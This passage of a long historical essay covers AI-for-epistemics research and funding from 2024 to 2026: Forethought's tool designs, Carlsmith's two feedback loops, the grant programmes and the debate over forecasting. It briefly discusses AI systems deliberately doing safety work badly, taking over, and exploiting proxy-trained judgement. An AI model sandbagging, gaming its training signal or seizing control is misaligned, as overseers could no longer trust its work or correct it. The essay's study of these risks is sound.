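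MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to take on more and more research. The computing power for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work developers got from each unit of it was growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, AI labour would grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort would grow by less than 5%. A year after AI systems matched the research effort of all human researchers, they would be doing about 24 times as much as people. On this basis, they expected a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, though they thought fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

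"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) describes a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 are packed into a single decade. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Faster research would not make people think faster or parliaments meet more often.

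MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted people to build and test AI tools for reasoning and negotiation before the intelligence explosion began. Many people who expected superintelligence thought humanity only had to solve alignment in advance, because an aligned superintelligence could handle everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse answered that some problems will come first, since AI may be able to distort public debate before it can help anyone govern that debate. Some opportunities will also expire. The United States and China might agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because a guaranteed 20% is worth more to each than a 20% chance of everything, but the winner of a race would have no reason to share afterwards. Officials might also be unable to use the help when it arrived, as civil servants working on sensitive subjects in the United States and Britain could not easily use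 the best models available to the public.

### Two feedback loops

Three days later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* applied similar thinking to the danger that people lose control of AI. He described two feedback loops. In the first, AI speeds up the development of better AI. In the second, people use AI systems that are still safe to improve their methods of making AI safe, their estimates of how dangerous a system is, and their ability to hold back when it is too dangerous. These improvements let them use the next generation of systems safely. Carlsmith thought that if AI sped up the first loop but not the second, people would probably soon build systems they couldn't control, unless they slowed down a great deal.

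Tools for epistemics belong to the second loop. Carlsmith singled out forecasting because developers can score the results and train on them. Good forecasts might show a company that its next model was dangerous, and AI negotiators might help it reach a deal with its rivals to stop development. This approach resembles Buterin's d/acc, which covers many dangers and technologies, but Carlsmith focused only on using AI labour to keep AI under control.

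He used the term *sweet spot* for the period when AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. If people can delay AI development for only a year, for example, he thought the sweet spot might be the best time, because they could use powerful AI labour during the delay. But he also acknowledged that practice at slowing down early might make it easier later, and that a plan to race towards danger and slow down only at the last moment deserves suspicion.

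The period might also be very short, or not exist at all. Carlsmith listed three reasons why the strategy could fail. People might be unable to tell good safety work from bad. An AI system with its own aims might do safety work badly on purpose while doing other work well. And any system able to help enough might also be able to take over. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed in early 2024 that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment, and should first find ways to enhance human minds. Carlsmith thought it would be foolish to give up on AI help before trying very seriously to use it.

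A reader objected that these categories sorted people's arguments and might not match the problems that real AI systems would cause, and Carlsmith agreed this was a risk. But the first difficulty on his list is real for epistemic tools, because people who need a tool to help them judge a question are often badly placed to judge the tool.

### The case for speeding up the useful tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt released through Forethought the same month, examined what people could do about the timing. It sorted the most promising tools by the stage at which each would help with a danger. *Epistemic* tools, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with moral questions, would help people see the danger coming and think of responses. *Coordination* tools would help rivals agree on a response. An AI negotiator could search for a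 deal using each side's confidential information, and an AI arms inspector could check for weapons without learning other secrets it might leak. *Risk-targeted* tools would carry out the response, for example by automating alignment research, protecting AI models from theft, or detecting a new epidemic early enough to contain it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expected companies to build most valuable tools soon after they become possible, so they did not think anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades. Extra effort might gain only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable tools, but many months or even years for tools that are hard to imagine or hard to sell.

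"AI Tools for Existential Security" argued that speeding up a tool by a few months could be enough to matter. Suppose AI systems become able to run a national propaganda campaign unaided in June, and somebody releases a reliable detector in August. Speeding up the detector by three months would put it in place before the danger. This is Bostrom's argument about the order of weapons and defences, applied to a gap of months. A short delay also matters more when progress is rapid. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, a project that is three months behind has less than half as much of it to work with, since 25^0.25 is about 2.2. People also need a tool some time before the crisis so that they can build on it.

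They suggested four ways to speed up a chosen tool.

One way to improve a particular AI skill is to supply data and tests for it. A group that wants AI to help leaders avoid serious mistakes could collect many known mistakes for it to learn from. Researchers could save their working notes and conversations, which usually disappear, so that AI can later learn how they work. A good test may help even more than data, because it lets a system practise automatically, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. The best test improves the chosen skill without making AI much better at everything else.

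The second is *scaffolding*, the software that developers build around a model, such as the news search that Halawi and colleagues added to GPT-4. Finnveden had advised against building much of this, because better models would soon make it worthless. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agreed that it might not last, but thought it could still be worth building if it worked during a critical period or helped produce useful data.

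The third is to influence how companies and governments use their computing power. Once AI does most research, the speed of progress on a tool will depend heavily on how much computing power goes into it. A small group might then achieve more by persuading one AI company to use 1% of its research computing for negotiation tools than by building such a tool itself.

The fourth is to remove obstacles unrelated to AI. A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy or a brand people trust, and an institution may need to change its rules before its staff can use it. The US intelligence agencies had working forecasting methods for years and barely used them, so this may be the most important of the four for government.

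Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools, and thought the right share could easily exceed half by the time the tools were having large effects. They expected each person to achieve more this way than in direct technical work, because the tools would direct far more AI labour. They also thought many people could contribute more easily here than in politics, where they compete for a few positions of influence. These are reasons to move people into this work, but the two gave no calculation showing why the right share was 30% rather than 10%.

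They also had advice for people who stayed in their existing jobs. Anyone working on an important problem could look for tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and results, and are almost within AI's abilities, and then document good examples of them. People in this position could also put off work that AI would soon do cheaply.

### Whether it would help

Developing these AI tools faster risks speeding up AI progress in general. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt replied that the effect depends on the tool. They expected a negotiation system to have a very small net effect, because it has little to do with the main line of AI progress. It might attract more investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. Automating research is a harder case, because methods that automate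 safety research may also help automate other research. For such tools, they wanted developers to compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with the benefit of the extra time the world would have without it.

The effort could also be wasted if companies would have built the same tools anyway, or if AI can later make them for almost nothing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt replied that the market might take a year or two to catch up, so a tool built early could still be ready when it mattered. They suggested choosing tools that companies have little reason to build, and work that AI can't speed up, such as experiments on living things.

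Some of the tools could do harm directly. Better coordination might help a small group take power and keep it from everyone else. A technology that lets people make binding promises would also let them make binding threats, and could start a race to extort rivals. Humanity might also use the technology to commit permanently to a choice before becoming wise enough to choose well.

Differential progress can also mean slowing down dangerous technology. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt gave this less attention because it means opposing people who want the technology, and if one company stops, another may continue. By contrast, anyone can speed up a useful tool without waiting for agreement, and few people will object. The weakness of this argument is that a developer who is wrong about a tool can also release it without anyone's agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still included slowing down risky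 developments in a wider plan. They also thought it might be worth supporting safer ways of building AI, such as agents made from language models and readable software, which are easier to inspect than agents trained as a single system.

### Which change comes first

In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025), Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Oly Sourbut described three ways the world might change before AI reaches its most dangerous stage.

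On one path, AI has modest effects until a sudden breakthrough starts an intelligence explosion. Governments then face superintelligence with roughly the institutions they have now, so preparing to automate safety research would be especially important. On a second path, AI transforms the economy first. People learn by trial and error how to manage AI workers, but many lose their jobs, a few become extremely rich, and governments struggle to keep up. On a third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements. Leaders who use the right systems understand their situation far better than any leader can today, although a public that relies on dishonest systems might understand it worse.

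According to the paper, people could influence which path the world takes, the first path was unusually dangerous, and speeding up epistemic tools would make the third more likely. It also argued that people working now should concentrate on early changes, because those are easier to predict and because more people, and far more AI labour, will be available to work on later ones.

Some people who work on AI risk would rather prepare for a sudden AI breakthrough, since few others would be ready for one. "AI Tools for Existential Security" argued that technology seldom advances in such large jumps, and that existing AI systems seemed close to being able to cause important changes. The paper expressed more confidence that the order in which AI capabilities arrive matters than that epistemic capabilities would come first.

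### From argument to designs

Someone who accepted all this in March 2025 still had little idea what to build. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Forethought released several sets of designs. The series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, compares building advanced AI today to landing on an unknown planet and stepping outside without checking for air. The five groups of designs cover public information, personal decisions, awareness of what is happening and what might come next, coordination, and ways to prove something without revealing secrets. Forethought called the technologies "(overly-)specific" because a concrete design gives builders something to copy or criticise.

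Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) covers the first group. It proposes extending Community Notes to the whole web and building a tool that marks misleading rhetoric as people read, and it estimates the cost of both. An AI-written note on a short post might cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Marking rhetoric for a single reader would be expensive. An hour's reading is about 30 pages of 20 sentences each, so five checks per sentence at 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per check would use 3 million tokens. That would have cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, depending on the model.

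The same group includes tests of AI systems' honesty. In a *flip test*, researchers give a model two scenarios that are identical except for which company or ideology holds each position. If the model's judgment changes in favour of its maker, the model is biased.

### Reliability tracking

Reliability tracking would give readers a public figure's record whenever that person makes a claim. The system would work in four steps:

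1. It collects the person's public statements.
2. It picks out specific claims, records their dates, and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. AI models compare the facts with original sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did.
4. It combines the scores into a separate rating for each kind of claim, and lets readers inspect the method.

Vague claims are the first difficulty. Suppose a chief executive says in January that the company's robots will be "in homes by the end of the year". By December, the company has put robots in ten test homes, but nobody can buy one. The claim is true if "in homes" meant test homes and false if it meant ordinary customers' homes. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings. If the system gives the first meaning a weight of 30% and the second 70%, the claim scores 0.3. An executive who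 made many such claims would get a poor rating for predictions, even if they were always accurate about past sales.

The system also needs a standard of truth for political questions. Forethought would let users choose the sources they trust, or would mark the subject as controversial. The first option avoids a single official judge, but two readers could then see opposite ratings of the same politician. In 2021, a critic of the truthful AI proposals predicted a similar result, in which each ideology would have its own certified AI.

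People would also try to cheat, perhaps by saying only safe and boring things or by deleting predictions that turned out badly, so the designers would also record who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. People with poor ratings might sue, attack the system or create a rival that rates them more favorably. Forethought's main protection against this is a public method that anyone can audit.

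Forethought hopes the system would change what people say as well as what readers believe. Suppose a politician gains 10 units of support from a lie and would lose 30 if voters learned about it. At a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 6, so lying is worthwhile. At 50%, the expected loss is 15, so honesty is the better policy. Where most people are honest, a lie is more shocking and others have more reason to investigate it, so honesty tends to sustain itself. Where lying is common, liars face little penalty. Forethought calls these conditions *high-honesty* and *low-honesty equilibria*.

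The argument depends on voters punishing lies once they know about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that people often keep their political views after a fact-checker corrects a claim those views rest on. If supporters would forgive the politician and the loss was only 5, the politician would still do better by lying, even if exposure were certain. Investors have more reason to care about accuracy, and Forethought suggests, as one possible first product, assessing companies' statements and selling the results to financial firms.

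### Ambient superforecasting

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting system that people could use as easily as a search engine. In its example, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. That question is too vague for its answers to be scored, so the system first *operationalises* it, turning it into several questions with clear answers, such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a named ranking by a certain date. The user can help choose these questions.

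A specialised AI model then looks for similar past cases, searches for recent information, and gives a probability for each question. It might also use the customer's private data. Finally, the system summarises the results and explains how they might differ from what the user wanted to know. For example, a country could do badly on the ranking and still have the best AI in medicine. The system could also warn users about subjects on which its record is weak.

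The best AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, so accuracy on ordinary questions is less of an obstacle than it was. But Forethought warns that language models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have seen. Some of the most important questions about AI are like this because they have few precedents.

The designers noted that an organisation will adopt the system only if someone inside it benefits. That person must risk their reputation on it, which few intelligence analysts had any reason to do. If the system succeeds too well, leaders may trust it on questions it can't answer. It could also help people plan crimes or grabs for power. And if more computing power keeps improving it, rich users could foresee events that others can't and get richer. Forethought's best guess was that such tools would do more good than harm, especially if many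 people had them, but it said this judgment was worth revisiting.

*Scenario planning on tap*, a companion tool, would run hundreds of simulated futures, with AI models playing the main decision-makers and another acting as "game master" to judge the effects of their decisions. A minister could use it to see how rivals might react to a halt in AI training. Forecasting depends heavily on clear outcomes, but nobody can check a scenario set in 2030 until then. A bias in the game master would also affect every simulation, so a minister might take agreement among the simulations as evidence that they were right.

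### When AI builds the tools

In all these designs, people were expected to do much of the building. In April 2026 Forethought considered what happens when AI does most of it instead. Around 2024, the main obstacle to good epistemic tools had been the quality of the AI models. By 2026 Forethought was fairly confident that developers could build several very useful tools with existing models, but nobody had put in the work. Forethought expects the lack of development work to become less of an obstacle too as AI takes over the building, and three other obstacles to become more important.

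These tools face three obstacles. The first is computing power. Teams of AI researchers need a lot of it to think, run experiments and train specialised models, so the organisations with the most money may be able to build the best tools. The second is trust, since a good tool is useless if people ignore it. The third is a lack of ground truth. AI became very good at programming partly because a computer can run a program and show whether it works. Forecasts can also be checked against what happens, but nobody has a similar test for whether an explanation makes a hard idea clearer. Developers can rely on human judges, but if AI makes the rest of the work cheap, those judges will account for a growing share of the cost.

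In November 2026, James Tillman wrote in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, that early reasoning models stopped improving on a task once they had used as much computing power on it as they had in training. Over the previous year, developers had begun to build models that keep improving far beyond that point, at least in some subjects. Tillman thought this was probably easier in fields where a model can detect small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking. If so, spending more on computing will improve answers sooner in those fields than in fields like ethics or diplomacy, where progress is hard to detect.

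Forethought worries about *epistemic misalignment* in areas where ground truth is missing. A developer trains a tool on some stand-in for truth, such as whether people find its answers helpful, and the tool becomes extremely good at producing answers that meet that standard instead of true ones. People can't detect the problem, because if they could reliably tell true answers from merely satisfying ones, the developer could have trained the tool on that distinction. This can happen even if the tool has no aims of its own, but an AI system that wanted power could also exploit people's inability to tell the difference. In Forethought's example, a society that relied on a subtly wrong theory of consciousness to decide how to treat digital minds might hand the future to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat ones that can suffer.

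Using AI to judge AI doesn't remove the difficulty. If each generation of AI judges trained the next and 5% of sound judgment were lost each time, only about 60% would remain after ten generations (0.95^10). Errors would shrink if each generation instead corrected some of the previous one's mistakes, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that this happens.

*Trust lock-in* can keep an early tool dominant even when better ones exist, because people use what they trust and tend to trust what many others use. Somebody might cause this deliberately by building an apparently neutral adviser that serves a political agenda, but Forethought thinks a mediocre commercial product is a more likely cause. A company has an interest in its tool praising itself and criticising competitors, and users who get their information from that tool may never hear a convincing case for leaving it.

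Forethought considered both risks for three kinds of tool. It is less worried about misalignment in *forecasting*, because developers can check the predictions and customers can see the track record, except when the forecasts are for the distant future. A highly trusted forecaster could also affect the events it predicts, since a forecast that a bank will fail might cause customers to empty their accounts. Forethought expects this problem to come much later. The most useful step now might be to train models only on old texts, for the past-casting experiments that Finnveden proposed.

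For tools that track misinformation, the main worry is trust lock-in, because a tool that millions of people trust to settle disputes would have enormous influence. Building a good one now takes editorial judgment and subject knowledge, and Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of both. That advantage will shrink if computing power alone becomes enough to build one. Forethought therefore wants responsible groups to start early and let outsiders inspect how their systems reach a verdict. If everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, the first such tool will come from someone less concerned about it.

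Misalignment is the greatest concern for *conceptual research*, or work on ideas, and philosophy is the hardest case. People are bad at telling whether a new concept clarifies a subject or only seems to. A system trained on their approval could exploit this, as Wei Dai had feared, and people might adopt it eagerly before anyone knew how to test it. Forethought suggests looking for training methods that we have good reason to expect will lead towards the truth, perhaps ones in which a system learns from its own attempts, but admits that it has no clear picture of the solution.

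Some of the preparation can't wait for better AI. Recording how experienced people make wise decisions takes human time, which more AI labour may do little to shorten. It also matters who builds the tools, because AI companies have the computing power but also have reasons to favour engagement and profit, while groups that serve the public rarely have the money to build the strongest tools. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that these groups test the companies' tools and publish the results. This might cost less than building rival tools and would give the companies a reason to make theirs more honest.

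## Who funded the work, 2024–2026

By 2024, people writing about AI for epistemics had long lists of projects but very few funders. Open Philanthropy had become the main one after FTX went bankrupt. In February 2024 it made forecasting an official focus area, which Benjamin Tereick announced in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024). Tereick had worked on forecasts of existential risk at the Global Priorities Institute and now led a team of two. Until then, Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had made its forecasting grants under Luke Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on differential intellectual progress.

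The new team mainly aimed to improve high-stakes decisions by helping decision-makers start using forecasts and by funding forecasts that could change their choices. Tereick said the team didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising and would probably try several. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Open Philanthropy's announcement said they had found forecasting sites addictive. The reader thought forecasting organisations should try to earn money, since having paying customers would suggest their work was useful.

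### Small grants for prototypes

Very few people were building tools of this kind. At the *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, held by the funding website Manifund and the research company Elicit, an organiser told participants that everyone who cared about the subject might be in the room, apart from a few remote participants. One entry was a browser extension that writes forecasting questions about the news page the user is reading.

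The Future of Life Foundation ran a fellowship from 14 July to 3 October 2025 to bring more people into the work. It offered a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and ended with presentations to possible funders. The foundation thought the programme "could be decisive in averting existential risk", because leaders facing rapid change might misunderstand their situation or fail to act together. It also expected better reasoning to help whether AI advanced suddenly or gradually.

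Several of the fellows' pilot projects continued after the fellowship, some with the Foundation's support, according to one of the organisers, who was replying to readers of Forethought's newsletter. The organiser was unsure whether there would be another fellowship. One reader doubted that the public would trust such tools, since half the intended users would think the underlying models had a left-wing bias and the other half a right-wing one, even if the models were perfectly fair. The reader suggested building a separate model with fully public training data. The organiser agreed that trust mattered and that a lack of it might still hold back some tools, but expected to fix some of the problems along the way.

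The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, put out a call for AI that could automate scientific research and forecast important technologies. It wanted AI forecasts because people can't keep forecasts up to date for every technology and every interaction between technologies, while software can run all day. Earlier grants in this area, whose recipients included Metaculus and the University of Cambridge, had funded projects to build an open-source forecasting bot and to automate part of AI safety research. The call also covered tools that design and carry out experiments in other sciences. Finnveden had wanted understanding to advance faster than technology, and tools like these could speed up both.

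### A different motive

Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that supports technologists with an interest in philosophy, funded similar tools for other reasons. In May 2025 it launched a $1 million programme with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech organisation. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 projects, chosen from hundreds of applications. Each received between $1,000 and $10,000 and had 90 days to produce a prototype, so the grants totalled at most $270,000.

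Some of the projects would have suited a funder worried about existential risk. Argument Debugger finds gaps in reasoning and suggests repairs, and Reward Hacking Benchmark tests whether AI agents cheat or deceive. Others came directly from concern about free speech. TruthLens compares different AI models' answers to detect censorship, and Truth Terminal ranks models on honesty and tolerance of dissent.

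Martingale Training, another of the 27, aimed to stop AI models from becoming stuck in their beliefs. The name refers to a rule from probability theory. If a reasoner's confidence in a claim is *p* now and will be *p*′ after it sees new evidence, then

E[*p*′] = *p*,

meaning that its expected future confidence should equal its present confidence. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of many claims, researches them all, and ends up 75% confident on average. Either its first estimates were too low, or it is reading the evidence in favour of what it already believed. A researcher can detect this without knowing which claims are true, which is useful on subjects that lack ground truth.

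*Cosmos Grants are back!*, the Cosmos Institute's call for its 2026 round, explains why the institute funds this work. It argues that people find the truth by openly testing one another's claims, and that AI could replace this process with "a single confident answer". A longtermist who wants to prevent a catastrophe might welcome a single answer if it were reliable and leaders acted on it. Cosmos would still see a loss, because people would have stopped checking. The two sides agree more about tools than about aims, and many longtermists also want rival AI systems that can check each other.

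Some of Cosmos's grants led to further work. A language model that tracks how words change meaning resulted in a paper at a leading computational linguistics conference, and a tool that turns text into diagrams became a startup called Wondering. These are good results for grants of this size and show that the builders were capable, but they don't show that anyone now reasons better.

### The largest call

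Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend far more. Its *Request for Proposals* offered a total of $8–10 million for "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning", with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Tereick and his colleague Javier Prieto wrote most of the request, with substantial input from Finnveden. Cotton-Barratt, Gooen, Carlsmith and Lifland were among those who commented on it.

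The forecasting half of the call covered work to make AI forecasts more accurate or more relevant, meaning more able to change a decision. Few people can do anything useful with the news that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45% to 60%. A forecast of emissions with and without a particular carbon tax is more helpful. The call also covered tools that split vague questions into measurable ones and tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast.

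The half on sound reasoning started from a prediction about AI companies. Coefficient Giving expected them to fix embarrassing errors, such as invented court cases, because customers would complain. It thought subtler biases might remain, since they would do little commercial harm. Flattery was the clearest example, because users often like a model that agrees with them. Coefficient Giving therefore wanted researchers to measure four qualities:

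| Quality | What researchers might test |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether a model finds misleading claims in a long text, and whether people are better informed after using it |
| Reasoning about its own reasoning | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it can explain its answers and predict its own biases |
| Consistency | Whether its answer changes with the wording of a question or the user's apparent opinion |
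| Handling disagreement | Whether it responds sensibly to counterarguments and describes opposing views fairly |

One proposed test checks whether the reason a model gives for its answer actually affected that answer. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and says the applicant's income is too low. The researcher raises the income in the application and asks again. If the model still advises refusal, income was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. Coefficient Giving also suggested an "arbitrator" that reads a debate and proposes bets the two sides could make, similar to the Center for Applied Rationality's double crux technique.

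Coefficient Giving had considered whether these grants might speed up AI development in general, by producing useful training data or encouraging companies to compete on benchmarks. It reasoned that the sums were modest, that the projects would use existing models instead of improving them, and that better calibration and transparency would make AI safer. It had also tried to exclude work that would make AI more autonomous or deceptive.

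The point about scale is convincing, since $10 million is far less than AI companies spend. The point about benchmarks is weaker, because Coefficient Giving also hoped that public test results would set off a "race to the top" among developers. Grants could hardly encourage companies to compete on honesty without encouraging some competition on benchmarks. The grants are therefore justified only if honesty is a better thing to compete on. That is plausible for reducing flattery but less clear for forecasting, where better scores may partly reflect better general reasoning.

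### The fund closes

Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026, the day after its deadline. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which ran the programme. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer of them than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It did not give a reason in either notice.

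A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the closure of the Forecasting Fund. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (12 March 2026) reported that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. Its spending on technical AI safety had risen from $46 million to $157 million in a year. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Fund gave $15.9 million in 2025, about a tenth as much. The letter also described a policy of moving money to wherever an extra dollar does the most good, which suggests that the leadership saw better uses for the money. It noted that AI had reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and subject experts predicted, but did not connect this with the closure.

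In March 2026, Coefficient Giving still listed "AI for epistemics" and forecasting among the topics eligible for its grants for courses, fellowships and conferences, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington.

Coefficient Giving had expected AI forecasters to match superforecasters soon, perhaps before 2030. Companies' systems matched them on ForecastBench about five months after the call closed. This is some evidence for Shulman's view that companies would build many of these abilities anyway. It is little evidence that they would also build the tests for flattery or false explanations, which they have less reason to pay for.

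### Whether forecasting was overrated

Soon after the fund closed, a trader named Marcus argued that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. He had led the rankings on the play-money site Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars betting on Polymarket. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on the field. He expected that much money to produce results as visible as hens freed from cages or lives saved by malaria nets. He compared forecasting to blockchain, saying that supporters of both had a tool and were looking for problems to fit it. He also thought forecasting felt productive because it was an enjoyable game in which people could be right when others were wrong.

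Several replies came from people who work in forecasting, most of whom disclosed this. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that much of its influence was confidential and he could give few details. As a public example, he cited a study in which forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. He said the study had partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better benchmarks. Rosenberg compared the institute to think tanks and public databases, whose benefits are also hard to trace, and conceded that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

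Marcus replied that people find it hard to accept an argument when their job depends on rejecting it. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Rosenberg was wrong. A bigger problem is that the institute's funders could see the confidential evidence and other readers could not. Another reader of *Forecasting is Way Overrated* noticed that little of Rosenberg's case remained without the arguments about AI, and concluded that the institute should compete for money with other AI safety work, which has to meet a higher standard. Rosenberg largely agreed about the comparison and argued that measuring AI's progress and risks deserved a share of that money. Coefficient Giving had just made a similar change by moving its remaining forecasting grants to other funds.

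There was more agreement about what funders had done wrong. Marcus complained that they had paid for websites and software instead of answers to important questions. A representative of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, also thought too much had gone to platforms and research and almost nothing to helping institutions use forecasts. The centre was advising a British minister's team at the time, mostly without philanthropic money. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. The grantmaker valued forecasting mainly for the habits it requires, such as asking clear questions and airing disagreements, and had recommended a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank.

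Marcus suggested that asking three smart people would often be more informative than asking a crowd. A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results, answered that the benefits of a crowd appear with as few as five forecasts. In the researcher's data, averaging cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about 60%, leaving about 16% of the original error. But economists forecasting experiments in their own field may do better than volunteers answering technical questions on a public website.

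*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* also appeared on LessWrong, where Lifland said he was more excited about detailed scenarios such as AI 2027 than about collecting quick probabilities from many people. He valued the scenarios more for the new ways of thinking they offered than for their numbers. Marcus expected AI 2027's predictions to fail and make people who warn about AI look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland partly shared that worry, but thought the scenario would still do good if similar events happened more slowly.

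Almost all of the debate was about forecasting. But Coefficient Giving had also run its programme on sound reasoning, which had hardly begun, mainly through the Forecasting Fund. Tests for flattery and tools for checking arguments therefore lost much of their support, though nobody in the debate had argued against them.

### Late 2026

The Future of Life Foundation became the most visible funder of the wider proposal. Its 2026 competition, described by Sourbut and Jacobson, required entrants to use AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge on three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. Experts still dispute the first question and have settled the second. The third is so vague that much of the work is deciding what to ask.

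The dispute over COVID-19's origin shows how much careful reasoners can differ. In early 2024, two people debated the question for over 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and two judges decided clearly for a natural origin. Yet six separate statistical analyses of the same evidence gave widely different odds, the highest about 10²³ times the lowest. To find out why, a reader has to search hours of video and long comment threads for the assumptions that separate them.

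The Foundation therefore wanted tools that would gather sources, record how claims depend on one another, and assess what to believe or investigate next. It also wanted other people to be able to check the results and add to them. It planned to use the tools in its own decisions, and thought good ones could affect how it spent millions of dollars a year. Builders would then have at least one committed user, which the US forecasting tools had lacked. By 1 October 2026 the Foundation had awarded more than $200,000 and said it was still investing in the area.

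EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, was another possible source. Its Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. One of the fund's managers explained in *Closing the LTFF* that AI safety had few other funders when the fund began, but that several now made large numbers of grants. The fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. EA Funds lists forecasting among the fields it will support, usually with grants below $150,000, but does not list AI for epistemics separately. It expects AI fortunes to bring far more money into philanthropy, and wants to start organisations early enough to use it.

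Coefficient Giving had meanwhile opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders to build institutions around neglected AI safety problems. Founders with plans for epistemic tools could apply, but they would compete with every other kind of safety project.

In 2026 Gooen announced that his Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) would stop developing new software and doing new research after about seven years, and that he was joining Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. He cited limited computing budgets and the possibility that transformative AI was close. QURI had enough money to keep its main tools running for at least four years. When a reader offered to take over and asked whether raising $1 million over two years was realistic, Gooen was unsure. QURI had usually asked for much less, and even that had been hard to raise. He noted that the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's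 Forecasting Fund had both taken an interest in this kind of work but had closed fairly quickly. He wrote that money from Anthropic might change the situation, but that he had not seen this happen yet.

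## From truthfulness to wisdom, 2024–2026

The standards Evans and Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2021 applied to what an AI system states. But someone can hear only true statements and still make a bad decision. Suppose the director of a regional hospital wants to close a small emergency department 20 miles away, and asks an AI system to help persuade the board. The system correctly reports that night visits have fallen by 30%, that closure would save £4 million a year, and that deaths did not rise after three similar closures elsewhere.

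The advice is still bad. The director wants a vote before local people learn of the plan, and the system helps with the timing. It doesn't address how long an ambulance would take when winter floods close the main road, although lives may depend on this. It also recommends closure without reservation, even though all three earlier closures were in cities with another hospital a few minutes away. Evaluators using the 2021 standard might object to the overconfidence, but they would find no false statement about the director's aim or the flooded road. From 2024, several writers used the word *wisdom* for what such an adviser lacks.

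### The competition on automating wisdom

That year Cotton-Barratt announced $25,000 in prizes for writing on how AI might come to think wisely, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. He ran it with AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers. He defined wisdom roughly as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, and philosophy as using thought to look for answers that nobody can observe. A plan can be clever but unwise if each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the planner forgets the original goal and ends up working against it.

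Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that wisdom might be just another AI capability. But he thought that AI systems of equal general ability could differ in how well their wisdom kept up with their cleverness, which made wisdom a question of differential progress. He worried about unwise AI as well as unwise people. In his most extreme example, an AI system wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later regrets it.

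The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges were Stuhlmüller, the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley, and Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies how AI systems make decisions. Wei Dai had also agreed to judge but withdrew because of timing.

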